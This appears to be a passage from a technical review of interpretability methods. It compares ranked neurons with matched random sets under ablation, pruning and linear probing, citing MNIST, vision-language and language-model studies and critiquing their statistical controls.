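*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) compared selected neurons with many random sets in a small MNIST network. The network had one hidden layer of 30 neurons and distinguished ones from sevens, which the researchers shifted at random to make the task harder. They kept the selected neurons and removed the rest, so a good selection should leave accuracy higher than a random one.

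Their criterion scores a whole set of neurons at once. They recorded only whether each activation was positive or negative, so each image produced a pattern of 30 signs. Removing neurons merges any patterns that differ only in those neurons. The mapping entropy measures the resulting loss:

$$S_{\text{map}} = \sum_\phi p(\phi)\,\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}$$

Here $p(\phi)$ is the share of images that produce pattern $\phi$, and $\bar p(\phi)$ is the average share of the patterns in its merged group, including $\phi$. If two patterns with shares of 0.6 and 0.2 are merged, $\bar p$ is 0.4 for both, and the merge adds 0.15 bits to the score. Merging two patterns with equal shares adds nothing, even if one occurs only on ones and the other only on sevens, because the criterion does not use the labels.

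Mele and colleagues searched for the sets of neurons with the lowest mapping entropy. When they kept about 3 to 12 neurons, these sets typically gave the network much higher accuracy than most random sets did, and often came close to the best of them. With only two neurons, every set did poorly. The advantage gradually disappeared above 12 neurons, at least partly because larger random sets overlap more with the selected set. On average, a random set of 22 neurons shares about 16 with the selected set, while a random set of eight shares about two. The researchers plotted the accuracies but did not calculate p-values.

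In a similar test on artificial data, they refitted the bias of the output neuron after removing neurons, because otherwise every reduced network would have scored close to 50 per cent. The removal had shifted the outputs relative to the decision threshold, much as zero ablation of neuron D does in the example. Such a shift can hide real differences between selected and random sets of neurons.

### Activation rankings in vision-language models

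Activation scores have also beaten random selection in much larger networks, although entropy did so less consistently. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) tested three of these scores in models that take both images and text. They scored the neurons on 7,000 images, masked the top 1 per cent and used 3,000 other images to measure performance on four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading text in it, writing a caption and finding the matching caption.

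The scores were activation frequency (how often a neuron fires), mean activation and on/off entropy. The table shows how much performance fell as a percentage of the intact model's performance, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Model | Neurons masked | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Matching | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Highest frequency | 11.33 | 10.40 | 8.65 | 0.50 | 7.72 |
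| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Highest mean | 6.82 | 15.50 | 11.90 | 1.35 | 8.89 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Highest entropy | 3.20 | −1.87 | 12.20 | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random | 0.85 | 1.62 | 2.30 | 0.06 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Highest frequency | 5.00 | 10.40 | 14.51 | 0.19 | 7.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Highest mean | 22.05 | 15.50 | 9.86 | 0.65 | 12.02 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Highest entropy | −2.36 | −1.87 | 6.20 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
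| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Random | 2.45 | 1.98 | 3.30 | 0.15 | 1.97 |

Masking neurons with high frequency or high mean activation did more damage than masking random ones in all eight comparisons. Masking by entropy did more damage than random masking in only four, and on Qwen it did less damage on average. In a larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, masking by any of the three scores did more damage than random masking on every task. The average losses were 7.99 per cent for frequency, 9.16 for mean activation, 5.25 for entropy and 1.24 for random neurons.

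The figures for reading text may be unreliable. The two smaller models have the same loss, to two decimal places, for each of the three activation scores. Different models are very unlikely to match on all three, which suggests a copying error.

The random control also leaves some doubt about the cause of the gaps. Wang and colleagues drew the random neurons from all layers without matching the layers of the selected ones. If the rankings favoured layers where masking does more damage, the choice of layer alone could explain part of the gaps. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over several random draws but did not report the spread across draws, so readers cannot calculate a p-value. Masking also suppresses a neuron's output, which can make a ranking by mean activation look good for the same reason that neuron D looks important under zero ablation.

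Wang and colleagues also proposed a score that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer through the attention heads most important for the task. Masking the neurons with the highest scores lowered performance by 18.38 per cent on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 21.91 per cent in Qwen. Ranking neurons by activation therefore left out many of those whose masking lowers performance most, although it was better than random selection.

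### Random pruning before retraining

Research on pruning provides more comparisons, but "random pruning" can refer to several procedures. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, distinguish three:

- drawing channels from the whole network without regard to layer;
- fixing how many channels to remove from each layer and drawing them at random within it, which produces matched random sets;
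- choosing at random how many channels to remove from each layer, but using a ranking to decide which ones.

Li and colleagues' "random pruning" randomizes only how many channels it removes from each layer, so its good results do not show that choosing channels at random works well.

In *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) pruned VGG-16 one layer at a time, starting from the last convolutional layer, and measured accuracy immediately after each cut. With every method, they removed the same share of channels from each layer. Random selection lowered accuracy no more than removing the channels ranked lowest by mean activation, entropy or several other criteria, except in the first four layers, where removing channels with small weights lowered it less.

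More recent results from language models favour ranking. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied four models specialized for mathematics or programming. To score each neuron, they took its mean activation on prompts for the model's speciality, subtracted its mean on other prompts, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of its activation. This gives the same order as signed class correlation, which differs from the score only by a factor that is the same for every neuron. They removed the lowest-scoring 5 to 35 per cent of neurons from each feed-forward layer.

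Removing the lowest-scoring neurons preserved more accuracy than random removal in every model and at every level of pruning. With only two random draws, no single comparison could have a p-value below one third. The consistency across models is better evidence, although the levels within a model are not independent, because each larger selection includes the smaller ones. Removing the highest-scoring neurons was far more harmful. Removing about 10 per cent of neurons in this way reduced accuracy on the speciality to zero, while removing the same number of low-scoring neurons lowered the larger mathematics model's accuracy only from 94.47 to 92.19 per cent.

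The results may conflict because the score used by Siam and colleagues depends on the task, while most of the criteria in the VGG-16 experiment do not use the labels. The networks and tasks also differ, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether this is the cause.

### Random pruning after retraining

Mittal and colleagues retrained VGG-16 for one pass after pruning each layer, then for 12 passes on a tenth of the training images. The intact network's accuracy on ImageNet was 69.9 per cent. After retraining, the pruned networks had these accuracies:

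| Channels kept by | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Large weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| High mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Few zero outputs | 64.7% | 56.4% | 42.2% |
| High activation entropy | 64.1% | 54.9% | 40.5% |
| Large loss gradient | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Only the ranking by weight size was better than random selection at all three levels, and its advantage almost disappeared when the researchers retrained with all the images. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, random selection was 0.4 to 0.8 points better than weight size in all six comparisons. The study gives one accuracy for each method and doesn't report how much the results varied between random draws, so gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one method is better. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020)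 also reports that choosing channels at random worked about as well as common criteria in most cases.

The amount of retraining can matter more than the choice of criterion. Li and colleagues compared six criteria on ResNet-50, removing enough channels to save about 30 per cent of the computation. After 25 epochs of retraining, the error rates ranged from 24.33 to 24.77 per cent, a difference of 0.44 points. In a separate test, increasing the retraining from 25 to 100 epochs lowered the error by 0.75 points. If a network pruned by ranking is retrained for longer than the randomly pruned networks, it may perform better for that reason alone.

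Retraining can repair the damage from removing neurons, so a ranking that only ties with random selection after retraining may still have been accurate for the original network. For individual weights, *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) found that criteria that better limited the immediate rise in loss did not necessarily produce better networks after retraining.

Siam and colleagues retrained only the models they had pruned by score. With 35 per cent of the neurons removed from each feed-forward layer, accuracy in the larger mathematics model rose from 57.85 to 73.84 per cent. Retraining the randomly pruned models in the same way would show how much of that final accuracy depended on the ranking.

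## Choosing neurons for a probe

A good probe needs neurons whose activations together identify the digit, whether or not the network relies on those neurons. Any of the rankings described so far can be used to choose them, as can the weights of a probe trained on every neuron. In larger networks, probes trained on ranked neurons have outperformed probes trained on random ones mainly when they use very few neurons.

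### Training a probe on a few neurons

The experimenter freezes the trained classifier and records the activations of *k* chosen neurons on labelled images. The usual probe is logistic regression, which gives digit *d* this probability for image *i*:

$$P(d \mid i) = \frac{\exp\big(b_d + \sum_{j\in S}\theta_{dj}\,t_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{m=0}^{9} \exp\big(b_m + \sum_{j\in S}\theta_{mj}\,t_{ij}\big)}$$

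Here *S* is the set of chosen neurons. Training changes only the probe's weights $\theta$ and biases $b$, which come to 110 numbers for ten neurons and ten digits. The experimenter then measures the probe's accuracy on new images.

The *k* neurons with the highest individual scores may make a poor probe. A perfect seven detector has only two outputs, so a probe that reads only this neuron can answer "seven" or one other digit. If all digits are equally common, its accuracy is 20 per cent, and adding nine copies of the same neuron does not raise it. Perfect detectors for nine different digits would give 100 per cent. Four on/off neurons would also give 100 per cent if each is on for five digits and every digit produces a different pattern.

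A greedy search, like the one used for ablation, can find neurons that complement each other by repeatedly adding whichever neuron improves the probe most. Choosing 10 neurons out of 100 this way requires training 955 small probes. The search can still miss the best set, because it never tests most combinations.

### Ranking neurons by the probe's weights

A cheaper method trains one probe on all the neurons and ranks them by the size of their weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used it to find neurons that carry grammatical information in translation models and language models. They trained the probe to minimize this loss:

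$$L = -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid i) + \lambda_1\sum_{d,j}|\theta_{dj}| + \lambda_2\sum_{d,j}\theta_{dj}^2$$

The $\lambda_1$ term, an L1 penalty, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The $\lambda_2$ term, an L2 penalty, discourages large weights and spreads weight across neurons that carry the same information. Using both is called elastic net regularization.

Dalvi and colleagues combined the rankings for different labels by selecting the neurons with the largest weights for each label until those weights made up a small share of the label's total weight. They then raised the share step by step and ranked neurons by how early they were selected. For digits, this would put the strongest neurons for each of the ten classes near the top.

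A neuron's weight in the probe also depends on the scale of its activations. If one neuron's activations are a tenth the size of another's, it needs a weight ten times larger to have the same effect, and the penalties discourage large weights. Rescaling every neuron's activations to the same standard deviation before training the probe removes this problem.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. They masked all but the top or bottom tenth of the neurons in a probe already trained on all of them, and they trained a new probe on that tenth alone. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for identifying parts of speech such as nouns and verbs:

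| Model | All neurons | Masked: top tenth | Masked: bottom tenth | New probe: top tenth | New probe: bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, German | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| Language model, English | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Language model, German | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

Masking makes the ranking look much better than retraining does. In the English translation model, the gap between top and bottom neurons is 54 points with masking but 8.5 with a retrained probe. The masked probe's weights were fitted to all the neurons together, so masking measures which neurons that probe relied on. The retrained results are therefore the ones to use when choosing neurons for a new probe.

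Even those results do not show how the top neurons compare with random ones, because the table has no row for random neurons. The new probe on the top tenth of neurons was also less accurate than a simple baseline that used no activations. The baseline gave each English word its most common part of speech and was right 91.6 per cent of the time.

### Why correlated neurons make the ranking unstable

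Suppose that neurons A and B are identical seven detectors, and that the probe needs a combined weight of 4 on them to recognize sevens. A third neuron, C, carries different information and has a weight of 3. Any division of the 4 between A and B gives the same predictions, so the penalty decides how they rank:

| Division of the weight | L1 penalty from A and B | L2 penalty from A and B | Ranking |
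|---|---|---|---|
| A = 4, B = 0 | 4 | 16 | A, C, B |
| A = 0, B = 4 | 4 | 16 | B, C, A |
| A = 2, B = 2 | 4 | 8 | C, then A and B tied |

An L1 penalty is the same for all three divisions, so training may rank either copy first and the other last. An L2 penalty favours the equal division, which ranks both copies below C. Ten copies would each have a weight of only 0.4, although together they would still matter more to the probe than C.

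Real neurons are rarely exact copies of each other. When two are near-copies, an L1 probe tends to choose the one that fits the training images slightly better, and another sample of images may reverse the choice. The choice has little effect on the probe's accuracy, because the second neuron adds almost no information, but it matters if the experimenter wants to identify the neurons that carry the information or ablate them.

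### What to hold constant

Probes, like ablations, need a comparison with matched random sets of neurons. The experimenter trains a new probe on each random set, using the same kind of probe, training images and penalties as for the selected neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed why the probe has to stay the same. They paired two kinds of probe with three rankings of the 768 neurons in layers of a multilingual language model. They tested each ranking, its reverse and a random order in 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In most comparisons using the same probe, the top-ranked neurons did better than random ones, and random ones did better than the bottom-ranked neurons.

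However, a probe using random or even bottom-ranked neurons beat another probe using its own top-ranked neurons in about half of the 156 combinations. One of the probes assumed that activations follow a bell curve and did badly when they did not. It also did better than it should have on some tasks by memorizing which label belonged to which word. A difference in accuracy between two methods may therefore come from their probes rather than their rankings.

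A probe's own ranking may not be the best one for that probe. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better on neurons chosen greedily by the bell-curve probe than on those with the largest linear weights. With larger sets, the linear probe's own ranking was better.

As with ablation, the test images must not be used to choose the neurons or train the probe. With 12,000 images and 200 neurons, breaking this rule would give the selected neurons only a tiny advantage. But with 100 images and 10,000 neurons unrelated to the digit, the strongest correlation between a neuron and the digit would typically be nearly 0.4 by chance.

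An untrained network is another useful control. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, placed probes throughout an MNIST network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Before the network was trained, test error fell from 8 to 2 per cent when the probes read its random features. An accurate MNIST probe is therefore weak evidence that training produced digit-specific neurons. Training a probe on the top *k* neurons of an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the accuracy comes from training the network.

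### Neurons that make good probes and neurons that do damage

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether the groups of neurons that make the best probes also do the most damage when ablated. They used four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. They studied 50 classes in AlexNet, with 2,500 images in all, and eight classes in the other three networks. For each target class, they divided the neurons of each layer into groups:

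1. They computed each neuron's average activation on the target class and on a random selection of other classes.
2. They used the difference between these averages as the neuron's selectivity, and its average activation on all images as its magnitude.
3. They divided the neurons into four equal strips by selectivity, then divided each strip into four equal cells by magnitude.

This gave a 4 by 4 grid with the same number of neurons in every cell. Hayne and colleagues trained a linear probe on each cell, then ablated each cell by setting its neurons to zero. They measured damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. A fall from first to fifth, for example, is a damage of 4.

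Probe accuracy was highest in the most selective cells, including those whose neurons responded more to other classes than to the target. A probe can use such neurons by giving them negative weights.

By contrast, the most damaging cell to ablate in all four networks was the one whose neurons were both highly selective for the target and highly active. Few other cells mattered much in AlexNet and VGG16, but ablating other cells also did substantial damage in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, especially high-magnitude cells in MobileNetV2. The damage varied greatly between classes. Ablating the most damaging cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer moved bookcases down by almost 300 places, while no cell in any layer moved juncos, a kind of bird, down by more than 60.

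The two patterns therefore overlapped only partly. Many cells made accurate probes but did little damage when ablated. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a weak relationship between selectivity and damage because they combined groups of selective neurons whose ablation is damaging with groups whose ablation is harmless.

Magnitude may matter partly because zero ablation can make highly active neurons look important even if they carry no information about the class. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would test this. Hayne and colleagues also compared the cells only with each other, not with random sets drawn from the whole layer. Those sets would mix neurons from all 16 cells, so the grid does not show how well a selective cell would do against them.

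### When random neurons are enough

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found that a probe trained on a random part of a wide layer can do almost as well as one trained on the whole layer. They trained linear probes to classify CIFAR-10 images using the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With a random 20 per cent of the neurons, accuracy was within 5 per cent of the whole layer's. Results varied little across five random draws, so the useful information was not confined to a few neurons.

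They measured how many neurons an experimenter can discard at random while the probe keeps, on average, at least 90 per cent of its full accuracy. The table gives these shares for four classification tasks:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

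The number of neurons needed depends heavily on the task. About 205 random neurons of ResNet-50 were enough for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but distinguishing 102 kinds of flower took about 1,640. Keeping 90 per cent of the full accuracy is a lenient standard for an easy task. An MNIST probe that fell from 98 to 88.2 per cent would meet it, despite making about six times as many errors.

The effect also weakened as the layer became narrower. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 with smaller final layers, the eight-neuron layer needed about 90 per cent of its neurons, or at least seven. Random selection may therefore work well in an MNIST layer of 512 neurons and poorly in one of 20.

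Most of the accuracy lost by removing neurons was in a few classes, so an MNIST comparison should report accuracy for each digit as well as overall. A random set of neurons might match a ranked one on average but do much worse on fives, for example.

Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with principal components, the combinations of all the layer's neurons that capture the most variation, but not with ranked neurons. When the number of neurons was below about 20 per cent of the layer's size, random neurons made worse probes than the same number of principal components. Above that, the two were close. Small probes can therefore be better than those built on random neurons, although ranking single neurons may not produce that improvement.

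### Rankings that win only at small *k*

Redundancy alone can erase a ranking's advantage as *k* grows. Suppose 10 of the 100 neurons in a layer detect sevens well. A useful ranking puts one of them first, so even a one-neuron probe can recognize sevens. A random set of 4 neurons includes at least one of the ten 35 per cent of the time, and a random set of 32 does so 98 per cent of the time.

A ranking that beats random selection only at small *k* is still useful to someone who wants a small probe or has time to examine only a few neurons. But it does not show that only the selected neurons carry the information. To test that, the experimenter can remove them and train another probe on the rest of the layer. If this probe is about as accurate as one trained on the whole layer, the remaining neurons also carry the information.

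In *NeuroActiSep* (September 2026), Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi found this pattern for only some models and datasets. They studied three language models, Mistral, Qwen and Llama, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes read neurons at the end of a question to predict whether the model was about to give a false answer, often called a hallucination. To score each neuron, they averaged a value derived from its activation, once before false answers and once before true ones. They then multiplied the size of the difference between the two averages by the size of the neuron's outgoing weights.

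They first tested sets of several thousand neurons on the dataset used for selection, using separate parts of it for choosing and testing. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
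| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

Probes on randomly chosen neurons did slightly better than probes on the top-ranked neurons in all three models. The top-ranked neurons did much better than the bottom-ranked ones, but that shows only that the ranking can find uninformative neurons. The comparison with random neurons was not matched by layer, though, and the neurons selected by the ranking came mostly from later layers.

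Derogar Odolou and colleagues corrected this in a second test, which used much smaller sets, in seven sizes from 4 to 256 neurons. For each size, they drew 250 matched random sets. They kept the neurons chosen on the original dataset but trained and tested the probes on two others, TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model at every size, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it with up to 64 neurons in Mistral and, by a small margin, up to 128 in Llama, but at no size in Qwen. The ranking was therefore useful on new questions, but how useful depended on the model and the questions.

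Derogar Odolou and colleagues report the average and spread of the random sets' results instead of p-values. With 250 random sets, a p-value could have been as low as 0.004, which would be stronger evidence than beating the average. They also did not rescale the neurons' values for the linear probes, which used an L2 penalty. Their score favours neurons with large values, so the penalty probably restricted the random neurons more, which could account for some of the selected neurons' advantage.

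### Five checks on a sparse probe

Another study from September 2026, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), tested the neurons that an L1 probe selects. The researchers trained L1 probes to detect false answers in Gemma 3 4B, a language model with 348,160 neurons of the kind they studied, and in a medical version of it. On three sets of questions, the probes for the ordinary Gemma kept only 10, 8 and 4 neurons. These probes detected false answers very well on biomedical questions (AUROC 0.974) but much less well on open web questions (0.628).

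Three of the five checks tested how easily other neurons could have been selected instead. Cavus and colleagues looked for unselected neurons with a correlation above 0.7, retrained the probe on five resampled versions of the training data, and compared the selection with the top neurons from an L2 probe. They measured agreement between the retrained probes' selections by dividing the number of neurons two selections shared by the number that appeared in either, so identical selections score 1.

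| Questions | Neurons selected | With a close unselected match | Agreement after resampling | Also ranked top by the L2 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open (web) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close match that the probe had left out, as expected from the example with neurons A and B. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probes can detect false answers without identifying a unique set of neurons responsible for them. Close matches may be common throughout the model, however, and checking how many randomly chosen neurons also have one would help show whether they are.

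The neurons selected on TriviaQA and BioASQ had four in common, compared with about 0.0002 expected by chance. Those selected on BioASQ and NQ-Open had none in common, but a probe trained on either dataset still did better than guessing on the other, with AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.809, so different neurons can carry some of the same signal.

In the remaining check, Cavus and colleagues suppressed the selected neurons and, for comparison, random neurons from the same layers. On TriviaQA, the ordinary Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent with the selected neurons suppressed and to 48.2 per cent with the random ones. On BioASQ, the medical model's accuracy fell from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent with the selected neurons suppressed but rose to 50.4 per cent with the random ones. Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as significant beyond the random baseline, but they tested significance by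 comparing the suppressed model with the intact one. Without knowing how much accuracy varies across random sets, we can't rule out that the one-point gap on TriviaQA is due to chance.

### The missing MNIST comparison

No published MNIST study seems to have compared probes trained on ranked neurons with probes trained on random ones. The closest experiment is by Mele and colleagues, who found that selected sets of about 3 to 12 neurons usually beat random sets at distinguishing ones from sevens. But they kept the network's output weights instead of training a probe. A trained probe could adapt its weights to each set, which would probably help many of the random sets and shrink the gap.

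Their method has an advantage for choosing probe neurons because it scores whole sets and can avoid duplicates. They tested it on an artificial network of 25 neurons, in five groups of five copies. When the copies were exact, the best set of five contained one neuron from each group. In a trained network where the copies differed slightly, the selection covered the groups evenly only when it contained 15 neurons. Because the method uses no labels, it gave weight to small differences between near-copies that were irrelevant to the task.

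Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, compared ranked and random neurons in recordings from the retina and visual cortex. They found that 5 per cent or fewer of the neurons could reproduce most measures of the whole population's responses. However, they plotted the best of several selection methods against the random average, which the best method will tend to beat even if none of them is useful.

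In a separate MNIST experiment, they trained networks with an extra loss that pushed 800 neurons towards responding to single digits. Individual neurons became much more specialized, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. Equally accurate networks may therefore differ in how much a ranking can improve on random selection, so the missing comparison should cover more than one training method.

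That comparison would take little compute. In each of ten copies of the standard 784-100-100-10 network, an experimenter could rank the neurons in the second hidden layer using the validation images, then train probes on the top 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Using 999 random sets of each size for each network would mean training about 50,000 more probes, but the largest would have only 210 weights and biases.

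## Whether highly ranked neurons are causes the network needs

A neuron that ranks high or makes a good probe may still play no part in the network's answers. Researchers who do find a high-ranking neuron can be tempted by any of three causal claims, which are easy to confuse:

1. The trained network uses this neuron.
2. The trained network uses the property that ranked the neuron, such as its preference for sevens.
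3. A network has to develop that property to do the task well.

Ablation tests whether the trained network uses a neuron. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the usual interpretation, that a neuron is causally important for a task if ablating it significantly harms performance on that task. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it present. The damage therefore can't show whether a network trained without such neurons would have done just as well. Retraining after ablation doesn't settle this either, because the remaining neurons may develop the same property.

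### Using a neuron and using the property that ranked it

A score can predict the damage from ablating a neuron even when the network cannot be using the property the score measures. Meyes and colleagues compared each first-layer neuron's incoming weights before and after training in their small MNIST networks, using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The more the distribution had changed, the more accuracy tended to fall when they ablated the neuron. Four neurons whose ablation did little harm had weights that had not changed significantly. The relationship also held on average across 400 neurons in 20 more networks. A trained network does not store its starting weights, so it cannot be using the change. The change presumably predicts damage because training altered the neurons that became useful.

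Class selectivity might also predict damage indirectly. Hayne and colleagues found that the neurons whose removal did the most damage were both selective and highly active. A fairer test of selectivity would compare selective neurons with unselective ones in the same layer that have similar activation strength.

A more direct test would change only the information used to rank the neuron. An experimenter could replace each activation with the neuron's activation on another image of the same digit. This keeps the neuron's relationship to the digit but scrambles everything else it conveys, such as stroke thickness. Ordinary resampling, which uses an image of any digit, scrambles the class information as well. If accuracy holds with same-digit replacements but falls with any-digit ones, the network relies on what the neuron conveys about the class. Because same-digit replacement uses the correct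 labels, however, it may help the network with ambiguous images and even raise accuracy.

### Copied neurons and exclusive-or neurons

The two examples from Amjad and colleagues in the first section show that scores computed one neuron at a time can rank neurons too high or too low. Such scores rank two identical neurons high, although the network needs only one of them. They also rank two neurons last when the class depends only on the combination of the two, although the network needs both.

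The rule in the second example, under which exactly one neuron is on for the first class, is called an exclusive-or. Suppose the four on/off combinations are equally common. When neuron A is on, B is on for half the images and off for the other half, so half belong to each class. The same is true when A is off. Knowing the state of either neuron alone therefore gives zero bits of information about the class, but knowing both gives the full 1 bit.

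Ablating the neurons separately and together gives more information than any single-neuron score. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the damage from ablating each neuron and $D_{AB}$ is the damage from ablating both, the excess is:

$$E = D_{AB} - D_A - D_B$$

The table shows the excess for the exclusive-or pair and for two copies of a seven detector, in a network that outputs "seven" when the sum of the copies' activations exceeds a threshold. Half the images belong to each class, the ablations set activations to zero, and the damage is in percentage points of accuracy.

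| Pair | Bits in each neuron | Bits in both | Damage: A | Damage: B | Damage: both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| Copies, threshold 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

A positive excess suggests that the network can lose either neuron but not both. A negative excess is harder to interpret because both copies and exclusive-or neurons can produce it. Ablation alone cannot distinguish these two kinds of pair, but their mutual information can.

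Neuron Shapley, a method by Ghorbani and Zou, combines the effects of many ablations into one score. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, notes that it takes account of interactions, such as two neurons that are both required to improve performance. The Shapley value is the accuracy a neuron adds when the experimenter restores neurons one at a time, averaged over every possible order. For two neurons, with $v$ as the accuracy when only the listed neurons are intact, it is:

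$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(A,B)-v(B)\big]$$

With the first pair of copies, neuron A adds 50 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. With the other two pairs, the reverse is true. Every neuron in the table therefore has a Shapley value of 25 points. Unlike mutual information, the Shapley value gives credit to exclusive-or neurons, but it does not show which neurons are copies. A layer of 100 neurons has too many orders to try, so the experimenter has to estimate the value from a sample of orders.

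Amjad and colleagues suggest using partial information decomposition, which divides a layer's information about the class into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. They would give little importance to neurons that carry only redundant information. They expect synergy to matter more in shallow layers and unique information more in deep ones. The exclusive-or example is consistent with this, because an output neuron that takes a weighted sum of A and B cannot compute it, so the network needs another hidden layer after the pair.

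*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that, in networks that solved several tasks, removing the most synergistic neurons lowered performance more than removing the least synergistic ones. Ranking neurons by the information each carries individually could miss the most synergistic ones.

### Paired ablations on MNIST

Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy by ablating each of the 190 pairs of neurons in the 20-neuron first layer of their MNIST network. For each pair, they counted the images that the network still classified correctly after losing either neuron but misclassified after losing both. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the single effects by the most for neurons 4 and 16.

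Neurons 12 and 19 show that single ablations can miss a neuron's role. Ablating neuron 12 alone lowered accuracy on sixes by about 30 points, and neuron 19 seemed to matter mostly for ones. But the network classified more than half of all sixes correctly after either single ablation and misclassified those same sixes when the researchers removed both neurons. Ablating neuron 19 alone would have given little reason to connect it with sixes.

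For some digits, the joint effect cannot exceed the sum of the separate effects. Removing neuron 12 alone lowered accuracy on ones by more than 80 points, from 98.4 per cent, so removing neuron 19 as well could not lower it by another 20 points. A pair's joint effect can therefore exceed the sum on one digit and fall below it on another, and overall accuracy combines the two.

Ablating two neurons together can also improve accuracy on a digit by more than the sum of their separate gains. Ablating neuron 5 raised accuracy on fives by 3.14 points and ablating neuron 10 raised it by 0.45, but ablating both raised it by 5.16. Ablating both also caused many errors on other digits, so the gain on fives does not mean that the network performed better overall without these neurons.

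Meyes and colleagues interpret the additional errors as evidence that some neurons represent the same features redundantly. That is plausible, but neurons that carry different information can produce the same pattern. Suppose the correct digit leads by a margin of 3, and two neurons each contribute 2 to that margin. Removing one neuron leaves a margin of 1, but removing both reduces it to −1 and causes an error, even if the neurons detect different parts of the digit. The detailed examples come from a single network, and the researchers chose some of them because the effects were unusually strong. The examples therefore show that large joint effects occur on MNIST, but not how common such effects are.

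### Training networks to be less selective

Testing whether a network has to develop a property requires changing how it trains. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos did this for class selectivity by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_k y_k \log \hat y_k \;-\; \alpha\,\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{j\in l}\text{selectivity}_j$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_k$ is the network's predicted probability for class *k*. The second part averages the class selectivity index over the $U_l$ channels in each layer, then over the *L* layers, so wide layers don't count more than narrow ones. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. With $\alpha$ at −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss.

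They trained 20 networks for each setting. These are the results for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

| Strength α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | not significantly different from ordinary training |
| +5 | not given | about 25% |

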